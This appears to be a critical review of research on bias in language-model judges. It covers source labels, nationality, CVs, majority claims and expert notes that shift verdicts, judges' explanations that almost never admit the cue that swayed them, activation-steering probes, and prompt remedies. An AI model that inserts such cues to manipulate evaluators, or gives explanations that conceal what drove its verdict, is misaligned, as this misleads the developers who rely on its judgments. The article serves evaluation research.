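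The gap of 0.13 among Sun and colleagues' readers is about 3% of the range from 1 to 5. On that rough common scale, people reacted several times as strongly as these four models. The comparison favors the models, because people were rating health advice that they couldn't check, while the models were rating uncontroversially worded statements that they already agreed with. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) similarly concludes in its subtitle that source labels bias people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models.

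A shift of 3% matters little for one score but can decide a comparison between two answers. If a judge scores both answers from 0 to 100 and picks the higher, a label that lowers the leading answer's score by 3 points reverses the verdict if its lead was less than 3 points. The number of reversed verdicts therefore depends on how many pairs are that close. Similarly, with a pass mark, a small penalty fails only the texts just above it.

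### The author's country

A nationality moved Germani and Spitale's models far more than the difference between human and machine. Across all topics, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points when the author was "a person from China". The drop was much larger on politics and international relations, a group of topics that covers Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza:

| Evaluator | Change for "a person from China" on these topics (points, against blind) |
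|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

Germani and Spitale call this a systematic bias against Chinese authors, but it varied by topic. They found no such effect for texts on the environment. On Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner gave slightly higher agreement scores with a Chinese author than in the blind condition (+1.2) and slightly lower ones with an American author (−1.5). On healthcare, agreement fell for the American author instead, most of all with Grok 2 as the evaluator.

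The explanations that the models wrote suggest why. Each of these examples compares the identical statement under two authors:

| Evaluator | Statement | "A person" | With a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | Taiwan is a sovereign state | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Deepseek Reasoner | The media should be independent | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Deepseek Reasoner | Support for Ukraine against Russia | 95% | 15% (China) |
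| Grok 2 | Universal, publicly funded healthcare | 95% | 0% (USA) |

In the first case, Deepseek Reasoner reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. In the last, Grok 2 objected that the proposal didn't match the American healthcare system. Both models seem to have rated how well the statement suited its supposed author instead of rating the statement itself. Germani and Spitale offer a similar explanation, that the models judge a statement against the view they expect the author's government to hold.

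If that is right, the effect depends on how well the claimed author matches the statement, not on trust in an authority or hostility to a nationality. It would also depend on which statements the experimenter used. The four models tended to write statements that conflict with Beijing's positions, so a Chinese author was usually a bad match. A statement in favour of the One-China principle should then gain agreement when it is attributed to "a person from China". Adding such statements for each country would test the explanation. Until then, a general bias against Chinese authors remains possible, and the small gain on Gaza is only weak evidence against it.

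Either way, the error is serious for a judge that moderates comments or ranks information. A Chinese citizen who argues for a free press would receive a far lower rating than someone of unstated nationality who posts the same words.

### Strong CVs, weak CVs and famous scientists

Reputation is an obvious concern in scientific reviewing, and journals often hide authors' names to keep it from influencing reviewers. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. The prompt listed ten criteria, from the research question and results to grammar, each scored from 1 to 5.

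The first two experiments used 500 abstracts and two false CVs for each first author, one impressive and one unimpressive. The baseline prompt already contained the author's name, so only the CV was new. The third experiment used 1,000 other abstracts. It compared a baseline that named no author with a version that attributed each abstract to a famous living scientist in the field, chosen from lists of 20.

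Weak CVs produced significant changes most often, always in the downward direction the researchers were looking for. Famous names came second, and strong CVs had the smallest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral reacted most strongly to weak CVs but hardly at all to strong ones. Llama 3 70B rewarded strong CVs more than the other models did, and clearly rewarded famous names in three of the five fields. Comments on code showed a similar imbalance, with the beginner comments having the larger, harmful effect.

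Sajeva and Merialdo discuss the direction and significance of these effects but don't give average sizes in their text, so the effects are hard to compare with those in the other experiments. A problem with their method could also create part of the pattern.

Many abstracts already had the top score of 5, so a strong CV could not raise it. The researchers therefore looked for rises among the tenth of abstracts with the lowest baseline scores and for falls among the tenth with the highest. But a score depends partly on the exact wording of the prompt, for reasons unrelated to quality, so the lowest tenth will include abstracts that scored lower because of that wording. Adding any text, even a recipe, changes the wording, and some of those scores will rise. Scores in the top tenth will fall for the same reason.

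Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it shifts scores in the directions the researchers predicted. Running the models at a temperature of 0 and getting identical scores twice doesn't remove it, because that only shows that the same prompt always gets the same score, and the drift comes from changing the prompt.

The samples were also small, since a tenth of 500 abstracts leaves about ten per field. Each experiment involved up to 200 significance tests (ten criteria × four models × five fields), and about ten of those would be significant by chance if no CV had any effect. The researchers also averaged the changes over all abstracts, which avoids the selection problem, and found that they were similar in size in every field.

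Comparing the strong and weak CVs on the same abstracts would be more convincing, because both add a similar block of text. If the strong CV led to higher scores over all 500 abstracts, drift couldn't explain the difference. The researchers have released all their scores, so anyone can run this comparison. Testing the famous names would require a new experiment, because the baseline had no author. Putting an ordinary name in the same place would show whether fame matters or whether any name has the same effect.

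Sajeva and Merialdo also conclude that smaller models resist author information better, and suggest this is because large models know more about authors and institutions. Their results only partly support the conclusion. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, reacted least to weak CVs but reacted more to strong CVs than Mixtral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Knowledge of real people might explain reactions to famous names, but it can't explain reactions to an invented career, because the prompt included everything the model needed to know.

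### When the author is evidence

As with the physician's endorsements of exam answers, a judge that shifts its score with the author hasn't necessarily made a mistake. For a single comparison, the right size of the shift follows from probability. Suppose that a judge reads two answers and thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is better, which is odds of 3 to 2. It then learns that a weak model wrote the first answer and a strong model the second, and that the strong model wins 80% of such pairs. Those are odds of 1 to 4 for the first answer. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the judge should multiply them:

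3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, a probability of 3/11, or about 27%

The judge should now pick the second answer, although it rated the first one higher. When the names are true, switching in this way would make its individual verdicts more accurate on average. The test by Lukassen and colleagues looks so damaging because they always put the strong author's name on the worse answer, which rarely happens with true names.

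In a benchmark, though, the same reasoning is circular, because the benchmark exists to measure how often the strong model wins. The name is evidence about which response is better, but a judge that assumes an 80% win rate will push the result towards 80%. A new model without a reputation will then lose close comparisons that it deserved to win.

The question the judge is asked matters as much. Sun and colleagues asked for trust in health advice, which partly depends on things a reader can't see in the text, so knowing the author could help. Even there, the label "Human Authored" is weak evidence because it doesn't show whether the human is a doctor. Sajeva and Merialdo asked for scores on grammar and the clarity of the title, which can be judged from the text alone, so the author's career shouldn't affect them. A scientist's record could be weak evidence that the results will hold up, but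 their prompt didn't ask about that. The nationality of someone who defends a free press is not evidence about whether the press should be free.

A label is also useful only if it is true. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) points out that the stated source can differ from the real one, for example when machine-written text is labeled as human. The person who supplies the label often benefits from it, as with an applicant's CV. A judge that receives only text cannot distinguish such a claim from a verified author field.

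## What judges' explanations and activations reveal about the cue

Most judges explain their verdicts, so a developer who suspects that a label or a fake citation swayed a judge can check whether the explanation mentions it. This works only if judges mention the cues that sway them, but most judges almost never did in the experiments that counted such mentions. Researchers have also looked for the cue in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes between reading the prompt and writing its reply.

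### Explicit and implicit bias

Ye and colleagues divide the biases in CALM into two kinds. A bias is explicit if the judge gives the cue as a reason, for instance by praising an answer for a fake citation. It is implicit if the cue changes the verdict but the explanation doesn't mention it.

The paper presents invented citations as explicit bias. But in its example about poverty, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not mention the invented web address, so if the address caused the change, the bias was implicit.

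A judge's explanation can also mention a cue and reject it. In the 2026 repeat, Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim that 90% of people prefer one answer and dismisses it. Over all pairs, the claim still won the backed answer 8 more of this judge's verdicts in 100, although someone reading that explanation would conclude that it had no effect. Checking whether the judge's explanations can be trusted would require reading those from the pairs where the verdict changed.

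### A ranking of authors that explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, counted how often judges' explanations mention a cue. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. People had written all the texts. The prompt attributed each text to a human expert, a human author, a language model or an unknown source. The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

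Each pair appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The researchers then calculated two measures:

Verdict shift rate: VSR = share of verdicts for the first text with labels A, B − the same share with labels B, A

Cue acknowledgement rate: CAR = share of explanations that mention the label as a reason

GPT-4o, for example, picked the first ELI5 answer in 62% of pairs when that answer had the expert label and the other came from an "unknown source". With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer in 44%, so the VSR is 18 points. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the VSR as the share of verdicts that flip, but they report these differences, which can be smaller than the share of flips because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The table gives the VSR in points.

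| Label preferred | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

They derive a ranking from these figures: expert, human, language model, unknown. Every difference is in the direction the ranking predicts, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Only one judge saw the expert label, on one dataset, and never directly against the human label. Many of the other shifts are only a few pairs out of 100. The gaps are also inconsistent. Gemini preferred "human" to "language model" by 22 points and "language model" to "unknown" by 5, yet preferred "human" to "unknown" by only 6.

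The labels also had an effect that the VSR subtracts out. Averaged over both orders of the labels, Gemini picked the first story in 82% of pairs labelled human and unknown, but in only about 56% of pairs labelled language model and unknown. If the labels only helped or hurt the text they described, this average should have stayed roughly the same. Naming a language model apparently made Gemini less inclined to pick whichever story came first.

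The acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges, on both datasets and with every label. The judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. A shift of 18 points means that at least 18 of the 100 pairs depended on the labels. If GPT-4o had always named the label when it decided the verdict, about 36 of the 200 explanations from the two runs should have mentioned it, so a rate of zero is surprising. Where the shift is only 4 points, one would expect about 8 mentions in 200, so a rate of zero is less surprising.

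The prompt may be part of the reason the judges' explanations leave out the cue. The judges had to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and a label isn't a quality of the response. The output format also put the verdict before the explanation, so if a judge followed the format, its explanation can't have shaped the verdict. The result may not carry over to judges that reason in writing first.

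### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six judges and six kinds of label: the source, the year of writing (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Three judges are closed models, available only through the developer's service, and three are open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each cell below gives the verdict shift in points, followed by the share of explanations that mentioned the label. A positive shift favours the human, 2025 or educated label.

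| Judge | Human or language model, ELI5 | Same, LitBench | 2025 or 1950, ELI5 | Same, LitBench | Educated or uneducated, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 6 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 30 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 6 / 0% | 7 / 0% | 13 / 0% | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 6 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 37 / 0% | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 21 / 0.5% | 45 / 1.5% | 37 / 46% | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% |
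| Qwen3-235B (open) | 7 / 2% | 25 / 0% | 32 / 57% | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 6 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 37 / 0% | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

The judges again almost never mentioned the source label, even when it moved Gemma's verdicts on stories by 45 points. For the expert label, the paper reports the same 18-point shift for GPT-4o as *The Silent Judge* and no figure for the other five judges, so the evidence for the top of the ranking still comes from one model and 100 pairs.

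Averaged over the five columns, the closed models' verdicts shifted by 22 points and the open models' by 30, although Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that closed models are less transparent but not less biased. GPT-4o and Gemini were the two least affected judges, and the closed average is near the open one only because of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. The difference in transparency also doesn't follow the split between open and closed models. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, mentioned labels almost as rarely as the closed models did, while Gemma and Qwen mentioned them more often than the other four judges.

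Gemma and Qwen also mentioned labels far more often for factual answers than for stories. On ELI5, 58% of Gemma's explanations and 76% of Qwen's referred to the author's education. Across all labels and judges, explanations mentioned the label about 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench, although the average shift was larger on LitBench (23 points, versus 18 on ELI5). Judges may mention labels less for stories because a recent date or an educated author sounds like a good reason to trust a factual answer but a poor reason to prefer a story.

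A mention doesn't prove that the label mattered, either. Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its ELI5 explanations and Qwen in 46%, but the label shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points, respectively. Under the paper's definition, any explicit reference counts as a mention, so an explanation that brought up the author's ethnicity only to dismiss it would count too. Gender was the only label that judges neither mentioned nor visibly used, and it shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points.

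Explanations are therefore a poor way for developers to check for cues in either direction. Claude 3 Haiku preferred the story labelled 2025 by 71 points without mentioning the date. Swapping the labels and asking again takes one more call to the judge and would have exposed the date's effect.

### Changing the label and comparing the explanations

Counting mentions catches only an explanation that names the cue. An explanation can also change its arguments to suit the cue, for instance by calling a text "mechanical" once a label attributes it to a machine. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tried to measure this. They call a judge cue-invariant if, for fixed texts X, changing the cue C changes neither its ranking r nor the measurable properties φ of its explanation e:

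Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The judges compared two summaries of a document and could choose either one or call a tie. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better. The judges saw them under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels that identify one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older automatic method.
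- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible badge that says nothing about quality.
- Reveal-After: the swapped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

The main measure for verdicts, label-anchoring in outcomes (LAO), compares a labelled condition with the blind one. It asks what part of the movement went towards the summary that the label favours:

LAO = rise for the favoured summary / (rise for the favoured summary + rise for the other + rise in ties)

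LAO counts any fall in verdicts as zero. If the favoured summary gains 6 verdicts in 100 and ties gain 2, LAO is 6/8, or 0.75. Because LAO is a fraction, it doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. If a judge never calls ties, LAO can only be 1 or 0, since one summary's gain is the other's loss, and a single changed verdict can produce a 1.

Five small open judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) called almost no ties when they gave a direct verdict in the blind condition. All five scored 1.00 under the true labels and about 0 under the swapped ones. A judge that followed the labels should move towards the other summary when they are swapped, and so score high both times. These judges either didn't react to the swapped labels or moved towards the same summary as before. Their verdicts may therefore depend more on the presence of labels than on their content, although Tapwal and colleagues read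 the scores as strong sensitivity to labels.

Two further measures apply to explanations on pairs where the verdict stayed the same. Explanation drift is the distance between vector representations of the explanations with and without labels, computed as (1 − cosine similarity)/2. Label alignment is the share of explanations whose vector is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label.

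Drift was between about 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. By their formula, though, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5. The two explanations would then point in nearly opposite directions, which is implausible for short texts about the same summaries. The published figures may instead be the share of explanations that change by more than a threshold, a measure the paper also defines. Label alignment was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.10 for the others. Even Mistral's explanations were therefore closer to the wrong label more often than to the right one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations adapt to the label. Tapwal and colleagues treat these scores as relative diagnostics and give no confidence intervals.

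The clearest evidence in the paper comes from cues of style. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 4 to 11% of verdicts moved towards it, and 30 to 55% of the explanations used arguments that fit the padding, such as praise for detail. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share of verdicts that moved to 9 to 14%, and the share of explanations that fit the cue to 48 to 70%. The criteria seem to have given the judges more ways to express the same preference. A protocol that makes the judge fix its evidence before scoring, described in the next section, did better.

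In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts once they learned that the labels had been swapped. The labels can't account for all of these changes, because some judges will revise a verdict whenever someone questions it. *Who Endorsed It?* and the expert notes on agents' work showed judges yielding to a claimed authority before or during judging, and *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested the same pressure after the verdict. Challenges that invoked an authority were especially likely to overturn verdicts. The new explanations often had little in common with the old ones, whereas a judge that had found a mistake would probably keep most of its earlier observations and correct one of them.

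### Looking for the cue inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment, and the next layer takes these activations as input. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and test whether a cue always moves it in the same direction.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this for judges that score a single answer from 1 to 10. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of seven cues. A note could say that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful, for example, or that 87% found it unhelpful. For the authority cue, a language model inserted academic-style citations into the answer. Their main subject was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the procedure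 ran as follows:

1. Score each answer with and without the cue, and keep the pairs whose score moved in the expected direction by a threshold of 2 points. The other pairs contain no bias to locate.
2. At every layer, record the activation of the prompt's last word fragment for both versions and subtract one from the other.
3. Summarise these differences as a single direction for each cue and layer. One family of methods averages them or finds their main axis. Another looks for the boundary that best separates ordinary inputs from the cued inputs whose activations lie farthest away.
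4. Add the direction to the activation of an input without a cue, or subtract it from one with a cue, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the score changes.

The methods broadly agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, directions from the same family scored at least 0.91, and directions from different families scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

The cues became easier to tell apart in deeper layers. The activation differences caused by a claim that the answer had been carefully revised overlapped with those caused by a hostile description of the author at layer 5, but the two separated clearly at layer 15 and were distinct at layer 25. The share of cued inputs far from the ordinary cluster also rose with each layer. But a classifier trained on the raw activations did best in the middle layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that early layers represent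 the wording of the cue and later layers represent something closer to its effect on the score. By layer 25, each cue occupied three to five dimensions.

Some of this separation comes from the boundary methods, which use only the cued inputs farthest from the ordinary ones. The changes in step 4 are better evidence. Adding a direction to ordinary inputs lowered scores as the cue would, and subtracting it from cued inputs brought scores back close to normal. Xu and colleagues tested this on three unfavourable cues and report that a random direction of equal length moved scores at most a tenth as much.

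Xu and colleagues also applied one cue's direction to inputs containing a different cue. This changed scores two-fifths to half as much as the matching direction did, but 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random one. The cues therefore share part of their mechanism, perhaps a general pull towards low scores. The matching direction so had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one, slightly below the headline figure. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether the judge normally uses it.

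Activations could also be used to warn when a cue will change a score. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that only read the text. AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Detecting the cue itself was easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, and worked even when the score stayed the same.

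Nobody yet knows whether this trace is present in exactly the cases where the cue is missing from the explanation. Xu and colleagues' standard prompt asked for a score without written reasoning, so there were no explanations to compare with the activations.

### Which cue works on which question

Llama 3.1 8B's score shifts depended on the benchmark. Its average score without a cue was 5.84, and differences between cells of less than 0.15 could be due to chance.

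| Benchmark | Majority, favourable | Majority, unfavourable | Citation, favourable | Citation, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | −0.78 | −2.46 | −0.05 | −0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −0.42 | −2.13 | −0.13 | −0.46 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | −0.43 | −1.75 | −0.04 | −1.05 |
| SocialMaze (social reasoning) | −0.39 | −1.55 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | −0.71 | −1.45 | +0.18 | −0.98 |
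| GPQA (graduate science) | −0.66 | −1.38 | +0.14 | −1.18 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.18 | −1.21 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.32 | −1.04 | +0.11 | −1.03 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.21 | −1.03 | +0.21 | −1.25 |

Xu and colleagues report that unfavourable majorities act most on reasoning questions and unfavourable authority cues on questions that need knowledge. The results mostly support the claim about authority. Medicine, graduate science, misconceptions and mixed exams show large drops, and a professor's endorsement also did the most damage on the fact sets of Wang and colleagues. BBQ is an exception, since its drop is large though its questions need little knowledge. The claim about majorities fits everyday reasoning and school science but not mathematics, which surely requires reasoning and shows one of the smallest drops.

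Surprisingly, a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful lowered its score on every benchmark, by about 0.46 on average. A plausible citation changed the score by only 0.02 on average. Llama 3.1 8B mostly lowered scores for unfavourable cues and didn't raise them for favourable ones. The other six judges showed the same asymmetry across the cues taken together, under both a stricter and a more generous scoring prompt.

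### From small judges to large ones

Researchers can read and alter activations only if they have a model's weights, and the work is cheapest on small models. Xu and colleagues analysed the activations of three, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Tapwal and colleagues used judges of similar size. Such models can show that a cue may take a simple, adjustable form inside a judge. They can't show how strongly a larger judge reacts. The average change in score under unfavourable cues was:

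| Judge | Change in score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.36 |

The three smallest open models react most and DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest open one, reacts least, although Xu and colleagues write that the effect doesn't depend on model size. The directions transferred only partly even among the three small models, so a direction from Llama 3.1 8B probably wouldn't work unchanged in a model like GPT-4.1.

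Judges can also differ in the direction of their reaction. A plausible citation did not sway Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the language models of 2026 strongly disfavored answers with invented citations. The cause of that reaction may not exist in a small model from 2024. Qwen3.8-27B would be a better model to study, because other developers have already retrained it and its negative reaction to citations is well measured. Recording its activations while it explains its verdicts on the 150 cited pairs would show whether the citation leaves a trace in them when the explanation doesn't mention it.

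## Trials of instructions to ignore the cue

The simplest way to counter a cue is to tell the judge in the prompt to ignore it. Unlike altering the judge's activations, this doesn't require access to the model's weights. Researchers have tried direct warnings, worked examples and prompts that make the judge write down its evidence before judging.

### What it takes to neutralize a cue

An instruction neutralizes a cue if it meets three conditions:

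- The excess falls to about zero.
- Accuracy on prompts without the cue doesn't fall.
- Both results hold whichever answer carries the cue.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs, but in only 50 when told that a majority prefers the worse one. A developer adds a warning about majorities, and the judge now picks the better answer in 80 pairs with the claim still present. A judge that ignored the claim would be back at 70, so the warning has either made it a better judge in general or made it avoid whatever the majority supposedly prefers. In the second case, its accuracy will fall below 70 when the claim backs the better answer.

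An instruction can also remove a cue's effect by making the judge worse. A judge that rejects every program is unaffected by comments in the code, but it is useless as a judge. None of the trials below includes all three checks of an instruction to ignore a cue.

### A warning, worked examples and self-reflection

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on their five judges, adding each to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the task.

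- **Warning:** One text covers all four biases in their study. On majorities it says "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment", and on experts it says "Fancy titles and citations can be misleading".
- **Worked examples:** The judge sees five solved questions for each bias. In one, a Harvard professor claims that the symbol Na stands for nitrogen. In another, 90% of chemistry students choose the wrong formula for sulfuric acid. Each example gives the right answer and explains why the claim doesn't matter.
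- **Self-reflection:** The judge must "check whether you are biased" and adjust its reasoning if so. The prompt names no particular bias, so a developer can use it without knowing which cues will appear.

The remedies were tested on one preference dataset, Truthy, and one factual dataset, chemistry, with the cue always on the worse or wrong answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five judges. The figures without a cue come from the paper's earlier tests.

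| Cue and set | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Truthy | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, Truthy | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

According to the abstract, the warning reduces bias by "up to" 19% on preference sets and 14% on fact sets. Each figure is the average gain for the cue against which the warning helped more on that kind of set. On Truthy, the warning gained 19 points against majorities but only 2 against authority. In chemistry, it lost 2 points against majorities.

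The cue lowered the judges' accuracy in only two of the four rows, so only those rows can show whether a remedy restores it. In both, the warning brought accuracy back to within two points of its starting level. Self-reflection recovered all the accuracy lost to the expert's endorsement in chemistry, but only 10 of the 17 points lost to majorities on Truthy.

Truthy was also the preference set on which lost accuracy was easiest to restore. Wang and colleagues say they chose the most vulnerable sets, but in their tables majority cues lowered accuracy more than twice as much on the Emerton pairs as on Truthy. Nobody has reported whether the warning can reverse the larger loss.

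The averages hide large differences between judges. This table shows accuracy with the warning in the two rows where the cue did damage:

| Judge | Majority, Truthy: no cue | cue | cue and warning | Authority, chemistry: no cue | cue | cue and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 61% | 72% | 53% | 38% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 40% | 66% | 40% | 20% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 43% | 72% | 51% | 20% | 24% |
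| R1-70b | 62% | 42% | 54% | 40% | 38% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 50% | 68% | 91% | 78% | 85% |

Llama 3.3 returned almost exactly to its starting level on both sets. DeepSeek-V3 recovered fully from the majority claim but regained only 4 of the 31 points it had lost to the expert cue. R1-70b scored 58% in chemistry, well above the 26 to 40% it scored without a cue across the paper's tests, so ignoring the expert can't explain all of its gain.

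Over both cues and both sets, self-reflection produced an average gain of 9 points for the two reasoning models and 8 for the three ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it works particularly well for reasoning models.

### Did the worked examples teach the judges to avoid the cue?

Worked examples raised accuracy on Truthy to 74% under a majority claim and 78% under an authority cue, both at least 10 points above accuracy without any cue. The authority cue had lowered accuracy by only one point, so the examples had little loss to reverse.

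One explanation is that the examples taught the judges to use the cue in reverse. In both printed examples that involve a majority or an expert, the option backed by the majority or expert is wrong. A judge could learn to avoid whatever the professor says. That rule would score very well on this test, which always put the cue on the worse answer, but it would fail when the professor was right.

Another is that the examples simply made the judges better. The paper's position test offers a rough check because it changes only where the right answer stands and adds no claim about experts or majorities. These are the changes in average accuracy with each remedy, in percentage points:

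| Set and place of the right answer | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy, first | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Truthy, second | 0 | +4 | −5 |
| Chemistry, first | +2 | +2 | −5 |
| Chemistry, last | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Worked examples lowered accuracy in all four rows, so they don't seem to improve judging in general. This check is imperfect because the test may have used different examples, written for position bias. But it makes the reversed cue the more likely explanation for most of the gain on Truthy.

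In the same test, the warning, which was worded identically in all of the tests, changed accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no claim to resist, so it probably doesn't harm ordinary judging. It remains untested whether a judge with this warning would mark down a correct answer because an expert endorsed it. A sentence that calls citations misleading might well have that effect, especially on the language models of 2026, which already disfavor answers with invented citations.

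### When the expert's note is sometimes right

A reviewer's note can also correct a judge's mistake. Brown and colleagues tried light remedies on judges that could run code and query databases. The remedies reduced the number of correct verdicts that a false expert note overturned, but never to zero. They also made the judges discard helpful corrections. Brown and colleagues therefore argue for defences that take the direction of the change into account. They also cite Hwang and colleagues (2025), who found that appeals to authority raised judges' scores even when the prompt included a counter-instruction.

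The wording of the note may be easier to control. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for types of error in an agent's work and varied the accompanying note. A note asserting that an error was present influenced the judge far more than one asking it to check for the error. Confident wording ("definitely") had more influence than hedged wording ("might"), and a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. A developer who has to pass on a reviewer's remark could therefore rephrase it as something to check. The note's effect also fell by about half when it appeared in the middle of the agent's record instead of in the system prompt.

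### Writing test cases before judging code

Moon and colleagues didn't test an instruction to ignore comments in code. Instead, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging, which made it stricter with all code.

The results cover each comment on both right and wrong programs, so they can show how much the comment sways the judge and how it affects accuracy. In the table, pull is the change in the share of programs the judge accepts. Pull and accuracy are both averaged over right and wrong programs.

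| Comment in the code | Pull, direct verdict (points) | Pull, test cases first (points) | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, test cases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 67% |
| Expert author | +2.5 | +2.3 | 71% | 68% |
| "Correct code" | +10.1 | +7.4 | 70% | 67% |
| Beginner author | −4.0 | +0.1 | 72% | 66% |

Writing test cases removed the bias from the beginner comment, reduced the bias from the "correct code" comment by about a quarter, and barely changed the bias from the expert comment. The judge was less accurate with test cases under every comment, even where they reduced the bias. A developer who cared only about accuracy would do better to keep the direct prompt and accept the bias.

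This result may depend on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the result of each test without running the code, and a wrong prediction could make a correct program look wrong. A judge that can run the code would avoid such mistakes, although tools didn't protect the judges in the experiments by Brown and colleagues.

### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues wanted to stop judges from choosing an answer first and inventing reasons afterwards. Their protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it can state a preference between two summaries of a document:

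1. For each summary, the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. The total for a summary is the weighted sum of its scores, Σ w × score, with equal weights by default. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

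They compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that only asks the judge to consider the four criteria before deciding. The table gives the share of verdicts each judge revised in the Reveal-After condition, after learning that the source labels had been swapped.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
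| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The protocol reduced the revision rate from about 81% to 14% on average, while listing the criteria had almost no effect. Under the protocol, padding one summary with redundant text or rewriting it in a more confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts towards that summary, far fewer than with either of the other prompts.

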